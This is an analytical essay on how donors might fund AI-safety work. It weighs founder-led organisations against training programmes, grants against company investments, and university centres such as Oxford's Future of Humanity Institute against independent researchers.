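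Coefficient says it wants "philanthropic founders", people who care more about solving a big problem than making a big profit. It is especially interested in those who have done deep research in machine learning, built complex or security-critical systems, worked as auditors, or started and expanded an organisation. It will pay competitive salaries and is using talent scouts and a referral bounty to find candidates. It will also consider public benefit corporations but not other companies.

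It also advises people who can't give the work considerable time over several years to look for a job in a good team instead of founding something. It advises everyone else to talk first to people already working on the problem, because an existing organisation may have expertise, relationships or scarce resources that a new one would lack. Applicants who decide that an existing organisation is the better place for their project can ask Coefficient to pay for a new team there. That option weakens the contrast between founders and hires, since it lets someone start new work without starting an organisation.

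Coefficient can approve a grant very quickly when it likes a founder. It approved an initial $10m for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 for September 2027. It should draw most of its staff from outside AI safety. The institute will do research, so the grant is an example of funding both research and a founder. Tsimerman's ability to manage 100 people is harder to assess in 12 days than his mathematical record, which was already public.

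For now, Tailwind is evidence of how much a large funder wants founders. Learning what those founders can do will take longer, because a nine-month grant made in autumn 2026 would run into summer 2027.

### Whether founders need to know the field

The longest reply to Kidd came from a commenter with a lot of experience judging grant applications, who agreed that more people should start organisations but thought the best ones came from people who also wrote a lot and came to understand the problem well as they went. Start-up founders who misunderstand the market usually find out when customers don't buy, but nonprofit founders get no such correction. They therefore need their own sense of what will help, and the commenter wanted them to show it by writing in public or to learn it from a mentor who did. The commenter also thought MATS itself suffered because almost none of its staff did the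 kind of research it taught.

Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but didn't need to publish original research or write on forums. He made an exception for research organisations, whose founders should often lead papers. Another reader asked how anyone could recognise good strategic judgement, which is a fair question for a funder who plans to select for it.

Kidd named eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He took this as a sign that the field rewards even its founders for technical prestige. But their research experience may be why their organisations succeeded. A list of successes can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out the researchers whose organisations failed and the people from other backgrounds who never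 got funded.

As a compromise, another experienced commenter generally recommended founding only after some time in the field, because new founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and little feedback when they are wrong. Someone without that experience could join a co-founder who had it. The commenter struggled to think of an AI safety organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced founder.

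This reply seems the most useful for a donor, because it requires expertise from at least one founder rather than all of them. It also reduces the number of new organisations the field can support, since each needs one of the people existing groups most want to keep.

### Feedback without customers

Another of Kidd's critics said that AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, the large AI companies and what people in the San Francisco Bay Area consider prestigious. The critic was therefore wary of people who set out to recruit large numbers of researchers, and more comfortable with reluctant founders, meaning researchers who end up building a team because they see more work that needs doing than they have time to do themselves.

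The lack of customers is a serious problem for hits-based giving. A start-up that can't sell anything will eventually close, but a nonprofit that achieves nothing can continue for as long as its donors like it. Donors who can't recognise failures will keep funding them, and the hits will have to justify much more spending. Coefficient Giving concedes much of this, telling applicants that nonprofits have no rising revenue to show that something is working, and that even a company's revenue may not track its effect on risk. Project Tailwind could add to the difficulty, because founders who know what Coefficient wants will have good reason to propose it.

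Kidd encourages founders to write a one-page pitch and circulate it for criticism. This could expose a weak plan before anyone has spent much on it, although most readers would come from the same small community.

Feedback would be much easier to get for some of Muehlhauser's gaps than for others. A security founder could pay skilled attackers to try to steal the weights of a dummy model. The founder of an incident-reporting service could count the companies that submit reports and check how many known incidents the service missed. But someone who advises a government may never know whether a law would have passed anyway. Donors who worry about flattery from their grantees could begin with projects that have an outside test, but they would then neglect advocacy and diplomacy, where such tests are rare.

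### Copies of existing organisations

Kidd's advice to join an incubator, circulate a pitch and ask for comments may also lead founders towards ideas that everyone already recognises. One commenter pointed out that METR already evaluates AI systems and that the company Goodfire already does interpretability. On this view, founding something is valuable when it addresses a problem that everyone else has neglected, so a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability lab would add little.

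The earlier calculation applies here too, where a 40% chance that someone else would do the work was enough to eliminate the gain. Duplication can still be useful, since a second evaluation group can check the first group's results, but a donor who funds a second group should do so because they want that check.

Kidd had partly anticipated the objection. He wrote that if good ideas were scarce, funders should offer bounties for new ones and support programmes that help people develop new lines of research. He also thought that existing subjects, including AI control, could absorb many more people. He may be right about control, since so few conference papers cover it. There is also room for organisations that apply existing research. Luthien, a new organisation presented by the incubator Catalyze Impact, is trying to turn research on AI control into something companies can use in production.

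### Growth and quality

Kidd admitted that he didn't really understand the worry that fast growth would lower the quality of the field, because grantmakers and training programmes could turn weaker candidates away. His most persistent critic replied that rejected people learn to look like good candidates instead of leaving, which makes good ones harder to recognise, and that some of them press the field to lower its standards. The critic compared this to the pressure on elite universities to make admission and grading easier.

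Kidd said he had felt little pressure of this kind. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every would-be mentor in 2022 and 27% for the winter 2026 programme. The critic replied that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection. Far more people now apply for each place, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether those who get in are better.

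Kidd had better evidence. He said that trainees' coding scores, their mentors' ratings and the jobs they later got had all improved, but he didn't publish the figures. The critic suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill. The critic also claimed that half of recent trainees couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, which Kidd thought was wrong. Kidd agreed that trainees now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy, but he considered this an improvement.

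A trainee who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes thought the later group seemed slightly weaker on the whole, though the earlier one had included more very incompetent people. Some of the later trainees didn't seem particularly concerned about the danger, but most were very concerned. This is one person's impression, and it is consistent with technical skill having risen while interest in the reasons for the work fell. To find out whether the change was worth it, someone would have to compare what trainees from each year produced several years later.

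Another commenter objected to the idea of multiplier effects itself, because people are hard to keep on the right problem and tend to slip towards an easier one that doesn't help. The commenter thought this had happened at MATS. If a programme trains 100 people and 20 of them do useful work, its multiplier is 20, and it may be lower if some of the others speed up dangerous AI development. The commenter also accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. The commenter then praised MATS as unusually well run and said the disagreement was about what most of the field considers worth studying. A donor who funds a training programme takes a side in that dispute, even if they have no opinion on it.

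Kidd was optimistic partly because of organisations such as Goodfire and Transluce, which the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch. His main critic offered to bet on how these organisations would turn out in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges.

### Focused research organisations

Some useful work suits neither an ordinary research grant nor a for-profit start-up. Many laboratories may need the same instrument, dataset or piece of software, but building it could take a team of engineers several years, yield few papers and produce nothing an investor could sell. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit start-up for building such things. It has a founder and a full-time staff with one goal, and it closes or hands over its work after a fixed period, often about five years.

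Such an organisation directs its researchers much as a company does in the model by Aghion and colleagues, but a donor funds it because no customer will pay for the work.

E11 Bio develops tools for mapping the connections between brain cells. In a 2025 preprint, its researchers and their collaborators reported labelling mouse neurons with different combinations of proteins, which served as barcodes. Software traced the labelled neurons about eight times more accurately when it used the barcodes. The team measured this themselves, in one region of the mouse brain, and the work has little to do with long-term risk. But other laboratories can test the method, which is the kind of outside test that Kidd's critics found lacking in AI safety nonprofits.

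Security software and treaty verification seem to suit this form best among the gaps on Muehlhauser's list, because a founder could specify in advance what the finished tool has to do. Advocacy in a neglected country has no such clear end point. Finished tools still need upkeep, however. Attackers will keep looking for flaws in security software after the team that built it disbands, so the donor should settle at the start who will pay to fix them.

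## The case for investing in companies

One practical reason for a donor to buy shares instead of making a grant is that a company can fund its work from sales. A security software company, for example, can keep paying for fixes long after a grant-funded team would have disbanded. Supporters of investing also say that sales show whether anyone wants the product, that private investors can add far more money than the donor did, and that a successful company returns money the donor can use again. A company can have all these advantages and do nothing about long-term risk, so a donor also has to ask whom the product protects.

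### Customers as a source of feedback

Austin Chen argued in 2026 that many companies get more feedback from reality than nonprofits that do research or build communities, because a company has to make something people will pay for. Chen founded Manifund and runs Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism, so he stands to benefit if donors back start-ups.

Chen's example was Effective Altruism Global, a conference series that started charging for tickets. He thought this was a great change because ticket sales give at least some idea of what the conferences are worth to people. But a charity runs them, so the example is a better argument for charging customers than for forming a company. A nonprofit that sells training or evaluations also learns from its sales what they are worth to people, and a donor can fund it with an ordinary grant.

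Chen also expects the coming wave of donations to create customers, because newly funded nonprofits will need software and services. He thinks it will probably be better for organisations to charge each other a fair price than to give everything away. However, much of that revenue would come indirectly from donors. If a nonprofit with a $1m grant spends $100,000 on a start-up's software, the sale is informative only if the nonprofit could have spent that money on something else it wanted. If the donor set the money aside for software, the sale mostly shows what the donor wanted.

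### More money, and money that comes back

Suppose a donor puts $2m into a company and private investors later add $18m. If the company could have raised $15m without the donor, the donation added only $5m to its budget, or $2.50 for every dollar donated. The full $20m is ten times the donation, but that ratio overstates the donor's effect because it includes the $15m the company could have raised anyway.

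In *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, Hillebrandt and Halstead set two requirements for anyone who invests to do good. The company must do good (enterprise impact), and the investment must lead to good that would not have happened otherwise (additionality). They concluded that donating can do ten times as much good as impact investing on its own. Their definition of impact investing is broad enough to include selling shares in companies the investor disapproves of, so the ratio is a poor guide to the value of the first investment in a small safety company.

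Additionality, or whether a donor's money funds work that would not have happened otherwise, is still a serious difficulty. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* mentions the concern that investors are unrealistic in expecting both social benefits and market-rate returns. A company that offers market-rate returns can usually find investors without a donor's help. Donors can add most by funding companies that ordinary investors hesitate to back, perhaps because the market is small or the founders refuse to drop an unprofitable purpose, but those companies are also less likely to return the money.

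Even partial returns can stretch a budget. A donor who gets back an average of 50 cents on the dollar and reinvests it every time can eventually make $20m of investments with $10m. But if each round takes eight years, the donor can't reinvest the first $5m for eight years, or the next $2.5m for another eight. Donors who expect transformative AI soon will put little value on the later rounds.

Occasionally the returns are very large. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124m funding round in 2021, and that by mid-November 2025 the stake he and his wife, Cari Tuna, held was worth an estimated $500m. Assuming he bought no shares later, his money would have quadrupled even if he had supplied the whole round. By contrast, the couple's foundation got no shares for the $30m it gave OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. But Anthropic was a successful investment,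 and a fair estimate of returns would also have to include the unsuccessful ones. Its share price also doesn't measure whether the company has made the world safer.

Money from a successful company also doesn't necessarily go back to reducing long-term risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, together with the founders' pledges and a scheme to match employees' donations, would dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Anthropic suggested using the fund for donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help with AI's effects on jobs.

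### How charitable money gets into a company

American foundations can make program-related investments, which are loans, guarantees or share purchases with a primarily charitable purpose. Godeke and Briaud's *Impact Investing Handbook* (2020) traces them to the Tax Reform Act of 1969. They may make a profit, but profit can't be a significant reason for making them. They count towards the roughly 5% of assets that a private foundation must pay out each year, and the foundation must pay out again any principal it gets back. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *What is Impact Investing?* says that when investors put social benefit first, terms can range from a return somewhat below the market rate to repayment of only the original sum.

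Under American tax rules, a purchase also looks less like charity if investors who cared only about profit would probably have accepted the same terms. This test is close to the additionality test, so a foundation that can honestly pass one has a good start on the other.

In an ordinary venture investment, by contrast, a foundation buys shares on the same terms as everyone else and hopes to make money. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, set up a $35m fund to do this. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that the fund has made about 55 investments, including in Credo AI and Fiddler AI, which it describes as working on trustworthy AI. The average investment is therefore less than $650,000, which is enough to help a company start but rarely enough to influence what it does once larger investors arrive.

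A donor can buy shares in a public benefit corporation through either kind of investment, but the legal form offers limited protection if directors neglect the public purpose. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, only shareholders can sue over such neglect, and those suing generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. A majority of shareholders can also vote to drop the purpose. A donor who relies on the legal form should therefore find out who is likely to own the company in five years.

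### Coefficient's policy on shares

Coefficient Giving will consider funding a public benefit corporation if that form would probably make the organisation more effective and the work has a charitable purpose. It doesn't expect to fund other for-profit companies, but it can refer the best of them to investors who care about safety if the founders agree. It says that funding a company makes its process somewhat slower and more complex.

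On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would normally give away any shares it received for investing in AI and biosecurity companies. It will immediately donate them, or the right to receive them later, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, though it may choose other recipients in future. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes Coefficient as a 15-year supporter of the charity. Manifund relays an expectation that the investments will total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, but the future value of the shares is uncertain. Grants will remain Coefficient's main way of giving.

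The policy addresses a conflict of interest that arises because Coefficient also funds work on AI policy. Suppose it owned a tenth of a company that sells security audits to AI developers, and funded a group campaigning to make such audits compulsory. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would rise. Opponents could say that Coefficient had paid for the law to enrich itself, even if it had supported the same law for years before it bought the shares. A stake in an AI developer would instead tempt Coefficient to push less hard for rules that might reduce the developer's profits.

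Coefficient Giving already requires staff who investigate grants to list their relationships and financial interests that could affect their judgement, and to update the list at least once a year. This list can't help much when the organisation itself owns the shares.

Tuna and Moskovitz had taken a milder step with their Anthropic stake. In early 2025 they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, which Tuna said would let them put any significant return back into philanthropy and dispel the perception of a conflict. They could not profit personally, but the amount they had to give away would still rise with Anthropic's value. Sending shares to a malaria charity weakens the link between a company's value and the funder's budget, but doesn't remove it, because Coefficient could respond to a windfall at the charity by cutting its own malaria grants and spending the savings elsewhere. Staff who recommended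 a company will also want it to do well, whoever owns the shares.

The policy has drawbacks for donors who care only about long-term risk. Profits will buy mosquito nets and can't be reused to reduce that risk, so for these donors the investment is effectively a grant. The charity may also get the shares' voting rights, unless the contract assigns them to someone else, and it has no particular reason to know whether an AI security company is drifting from its purpose.

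### When revenue tracks risk

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, a Transformer opinion piece, Geoff Ralston compared AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300bn industry. He argued that cybersecurity doesn't slow the internet economy down, because companies can only innovate at scale if customers and regulators trust their systems. He expects AI to follow the same course. Ralston is a former president of Y Combinator and the founder of the Safe AI Fund, which invests in the kind of companies he recommends, so he profits if other investors agree with him.

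Cybersecurity is a good model when the buyer would suffer the harm. A shop that loses a week's sales to an attack has a reason to buy protection and to drop a supplier whose product doesn't work. In a catastrophe, though, most of the harm would fall on people who had bought nothing.

Suppose an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident, and a safety product would halve that to 1%. The product costs $1m a year to supply. Its value to the developer and to everyone else depends on who would bear the loss:

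| Who bears the loss | Developer's loss | Strangers' loss | Yearly value to developer | Yearly value to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $200m | none | $2m | none |
| Mostly strangers | $20m | $20bn | $200,000 | $200m |

The developer would buy the product in the first case but refuse it in the second, where it would do about 100 times as much good. A start-up that pursued revenue would move from the second market to the first, and its growing sales would look like success even though it was doing less good.

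A law could change this by making the developer pay for the harm it causes. But a developer worth $1bn can't lose more than that in a $20bn accident, so it would value the product at about $10m a year instead of $200m. It would still buy the product at that value, but might not buy a more expensive one with the same benefit. Compulsory insurance or safety standards could also create customers. Companies that protect people other than their customers therefore tend to depend on policy, so a shareholder that also funds policy work would have its worst conflict of interest when investing in them.

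Buyers sometimes want the wrong thing, or want the right thing too late. An AI developer that pays a company to test its models may prefer a lenient tester, so a strict one could lose business by doing its job well. A company that can make vaccines quickly, as Alvea tried to do during the Covid pandemic, has eager customers during an outbreak but few between outbreaks, when preparation would help most.

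### The pull of investors

Critics of investing can also object that funding goes to the ideas that please investors. Venture investors depend on a few big hits, so they look for big markets. A founder might be able to build either a tool for checking whether countries are following an AI treaty, which a handful of governments might buy, or compliance software for thousands of companies. She will find the compliance software much easier to pitch, and may even come to believe that it matters more.

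Her defenders could reply that nonprofit founders have to please donors instead, and that neither the founders nor the donors have customers to show them when they are wrong. A founder can also look for investors who share her purpose, such as Ralston's fund or Halcyon Futures, which makes venture investments of up to $5m and sometimes much more.

The reply is fair as a comparison with grants, but it doesn't solve the problem of strangers. Customers will correct a founder who misjudges what they want, but not one who has stopped protecting people who never buy anything. Sympathetic early investors can tolerate a small market for a while, but a company that needs $50m will probably have to raise most of it from investors who can't. Ralston accepts part of the objection. He thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for the gravest dangers, including AI systems that pursue goals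 their makers didn't intend, and that these dangers call for public money, international cooperation and sustained research.

### What safety companies have shown so far

Ralston names three companies his fund has invested in. Chimera Cybersecurity sells small businesses an AI system that defends them against attacks as they happen. Its customers are the ones harmed if the defence fails, so its sales should be a reasonable sign of whether the product works, but attacks on small businesses are far less serious than a global catastrophe. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to verify for an organisation where in the world an AI model is running. That could help governments enforce limits on AI, which would protect people other than Lucid's customers, though a customer might buy it only to satisfy its own lawyers.

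The AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Insurance is promising because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to measure how likely they are. But it would care only about losses up to the policy limit, which would be far below the cost of a catastrophe.

Ralston describes what the three companies do but gives no sales figures or evidence that any of them has reduced a risk. Halcyon Futures publishes more figures, counting 30 organisations and companies launched, $500m in further funding raised and 200 career changes supported. The $500m covers nonprofits as well as companies and, like Resolution's $160m, reflects other funders' confidence in the teams. Some of those funders may have relied on Halcyon's judgement, in which case their funding is not independent evidence of the teams' quality.

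Better evidence would differ from company to company. Chimera could compare successful attacks on its customers with those on similar businesses that didn't buy the product. Lucid could pay outsiders to fake a computer's location and publish how often they succeeded. The AI Underwriting Company could check whether developers that meet its standards have fewer accidents than those that don't, once there are enough policies to compare. A donor investing a few million dollars could require companies to publish such results, which few ordinary investors would have reason to do.

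## Whether research is better funded inside or outside universities

A donor who invests in a company can agree terms with its founders, but one who funds a research centre at a university also depends on the department that houses it. The department controls hiring, pay and contracts, and may care little about the centre's purpose. Donors funded research on long-term risk this way at Oxford for 19 years, until the university closed the centre.

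### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70m in all. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the fullest history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete.

In its early years FHI had three paid researchers besides Bostrom and very little unrestricted money. It had to bid for ordinary academic grants and do the work those grants specified. A European Union project paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9m for a study of whether insurers that used the same risk models might fail together. Sandberg thought the Amlin work was useful but not a natural fit. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute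 produced 40 journal papers and five books, though Sandberg suspects that it did a fair amount of this work more to satisfy grants than to advance its mission.

FHI's best-known work took longer. In 2008 it published a collection of essays on global catastrophic risks and held a conference that brought together people who had studied them separately. Bostrom began a book on such risks in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers while he was writing it. Three researchers later used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the chance that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity, which strengthened the case that the greater danger comes from human activity. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wide audience, and the British prime minister quoted him at the United Nations.

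After two years, Bostrom's book was still unfinished and its subject had changed. That supports patient funding, although Sandberg acknowledges that FHI's associates elsewhere largely built many of these fields.

After *Superintelligence*, money stopped being FHI's main constraint. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and much of it remained unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to hire people quickly, and from 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's staff counted 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

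Suppose a donor gives a university research centre £10m to employ 20 researchers for five years at £100,000 each a year. If the faculty can appoint only four researchers a year, all starting at the beginning of the year, the centre will get 60 years of work instead of 100. It will end the five years with £4m unspent, even if nobody leaves.

Delay can also defeat a project's purpose. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a Covid forecasting project in the first wave and wanted to expand it to warn the world about a second. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but accepting it through the university was too difficult, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

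The faculty had grievances too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Staff used the wrong email service, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty kept paying for. These were small matters, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty's administrators therefore had to answer for a big organisation whose work many of their colleagues did not much value.

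FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was poorly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, writing in a letter that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg's list of failures includes much the same complaint.

A critic was about to release a 1996 email in which Bostrom had made a racist claim about intelligence, so in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

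In its statement, the university recognised FHI's important contribution to the field but said of the closure only that it was decided after one of the university's regular reviews of how it organises research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and had told him the email played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. The chair of the faculty declined an interview, so most of the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough's publisher, Asterisk, discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest donor. But the former staff blame their own director as well as the faculty, which makes their account more believable than a simple complaint about bureaucracy.

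FHI's AI governance group, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and still operates as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom has said he wishes he had ended FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. A donor could prepare for such a departure by agreeing at the start that unspent money will follow the team.

### A conventional institute and a lasting one

The Global Priorities Institute, which was more conventional than FHI, has also closed, so FHI's oddness may not fully explain its failure. Ough had mentioned the Global Priorities Institute as proof that a centre similar to FHI could survive Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute confirms on its website that it shut at the end of July 2025, after seven years, but gives no reason.

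By ordinary academic standards, it had done well. Its philosophers and economists published in leading journals and ran 20 workshops. Junior researchers from its economics programme went on to universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Some of its papers challenged views common among its supporters. David Thorstad, for example, published one on mistakes in how people calculate the value of reducing existential risk, and another arguing against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human control.

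The Global Priorities Institute relied heavily on one donor. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* records that the institute began in January 2018 with £2m from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2m from two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy later gave £2.065m towards its operating costs, then recommended two more grants totalling £2.395m for the same purpose. An institute that needs new grants for its running costs can close because the donor stops paying, the university loses interest or the leaders want to do something else. The closure notice is consistent with any of these.

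Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has lasted longer. The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*, they announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, and Price then approached FHI about joint bids for academic grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director.

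CSER is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also teaches master's and doctoral students. A staff list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, includes an assistant professor who works on health security. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* names the economist Partha Dasgupta as chair of CSER's management board and credits the centre with advising philanthropic funders and new research centres outside universities, and with helping to set up an all-party group in the British Parliament. The university wrote this to publicise the centre's influence, so it probably leaves out work that had no effect.

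The centre still seeks gifts through the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page. But its teaching, an ordinary academic post and the support of well-known professors give the university reasons to keep it that a donor's money alone would not. FHI had no teaching duties, which its researchers enjoyed, but this may have made it easier to close.

This explanation is only plausible, because it rests on one survivor and two closures. Survival is also a poor measure of value, and FHI may have achieved more in 19 years than a more cooperative institute would have in 40. Before funding a university centre, a donor should at least find out who in the department wants it there and how long its last few appointments took.

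### Whether the university or the money is the obstacle

At first, FHI's grants restricted what it could study. Later it had money it could use freely, but the faculty restricted whom it could hire. Being part of a university therefore never guaranteed FHI the freedom that gives universities their advantage in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum.

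*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides much better evidence on the terms of funding. It compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American charity, with biologists who depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. Both groups worked at universities and similar institutions, but their funding came on very different terms.

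| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Usually three to five years |
| What the funder chooses | A person | A project with stated aims |
| First review | Lenient | As strict as any other |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Money tapers off over two years | Money stops |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists it expects to do well, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would not show the effect of its funding. The study instead compared about 70 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, giving more weight to award winners whose records made them likely candidates for appointment. It then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that the programme would not get credit for scientists who had always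 published more.

The appointments increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Because their total output grew by a similar amount, flops remained about the same share of their papers, while the share of top papers rose by about 40%. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new areas.

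The matching used scientists' records, but the judges at Howard Hughes may have spotted people on the verge of a breakthrough that those records didn't yet reflect. If so, their selection explains some of the 96%, rather than the funding terms. The appointments also brought more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate how much of the gain came from freedom or from the longer period. Everyone in the study was already an excellent biologist with a working laboratory, so a donor shouldn't expect the same result from giving a recent graduate five unsupervised years to work on AI safety.

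Fast Grants began in April 2020 to fund Covid research and aimed to decide on applications within 48 hours. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021), who ran the program, report a survey of its recipients. When asked how much their research would change if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, 78% answered "a lot". In answer to related questions, 62% said they would work outside their usual field and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others thought unlikely. More than half said that grant applications took up over a quarter of their time.

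The question about existing funding was sensible because it kept the amount of money fixed rather than inviting people to ask for more. But "a lot" can mean anything from a new method to a new subject, and few people would say they wanted to be constrained. The sample was also narrow, since it contained only people who had won a Fast Grant and were answering a funder known to dislike the usual restrictions. The answers are good evidence that many capable scientists felt held back, but they can't show that the research they would have chosen was better.

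The survey and the Howard Hughes results suggest that donors could get much of the freedom they want without leaving universities. They would still face the problem that stopped FHI from spending its money. Howard Hughes partly avoids this problem by employing its scientists itself while they keep their laboratories at their universities. A donor who did the same could avoid a faculty's hiring procedures, but the faculty could still refuse to host the researchers.

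### The case for independent research

Some people can't wait for a university post or wouldn't get one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, specialised in funding them. Its grants usually ranged from $10,000 to $150,000. While raising money in late 2024, it argued that other funders could take six months to two years to enter a new subject, and that most large ones had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. It was also willing to fund odd or controversial projects if they had a plausible chance of doing a lot of good.

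The fund wanted researchers who could criticise AI companies without worrying about a job at one. It also helped newcomers. In most rounds of MATS, the training programme that Ryan Kidd runs, over two-thirds of trainees applied to the fund, often to continue their research while looking for a job.

Small grants let a donor find out cheaply which researchers are good. The fund assumed that a year of someone's work would cost about $100,000, so it could support ten people for six months each for $500,000. FHI tested people by giving them contracts for two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Ten two-year contracts at the same annual cost would come to $2m. But six months is a short time to judge a researcher, and it favours those who choose problems with quick results.

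Independent money can move very fast, as the decision times that Manifund has collected show.

| Source of money | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, now longer |
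| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | Not stated | Within 3 months |

The Long-Term Future Fund admitted that its response times varied and that being one of its grantees could be a poor experience. Small funds have few staff, and somebody has to read each application, even for a small grant.

### Careers, review and donors

A researcher living on six-month grants has to start looking for the next one almost at once. That encourages safe projects, a fault critics also find in short federal grants. Independent researchers often have no senior colleague to learn from and nobody to take over their work if they leave. Comparing them only with tenured professors would be unfair, since most people at FHI were also on temporary contracts. But a three-year contract lets someone begin a project that may produce no results in the first year.

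Employees also have procedures that protect them when they become controversial. Oxford investigated Bostrom for about seven months and then restored him to his post. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth three days after announcing its awards, because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received one grant from the fund but lost the rest of the recommended money. A donor is free to do this and may have good reasons, but a researcher who depends on a few donors has much less protection than one with an employer.

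Research outside universities can suffer from weak review. In a university, other academics review researchers' papers before a journal accepts them, and review the researchers themselves before a promotion. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI's aim is closer to what a donor wants but harder for an outsider to check. Independent researchers can publish a mistaken idea in an online post and win more funding if their small community likes it.

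A donor may check a grant only briefly. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to take a chance on someone, but it can't replace a close reading of what the person later produces. Donors could pay specialists to do that reading and publish their reports. Some independent researchers also submit to journals and conferences, which takes time but lets strangers find their errors.

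Peer review can protect disagreement too. The Global Priorities Institute published Thorstad's criticisms while a funder committed to reducing existential risk paid its running costs. An independent researcher with the same criticisms might hesitate to put them in a grant application.

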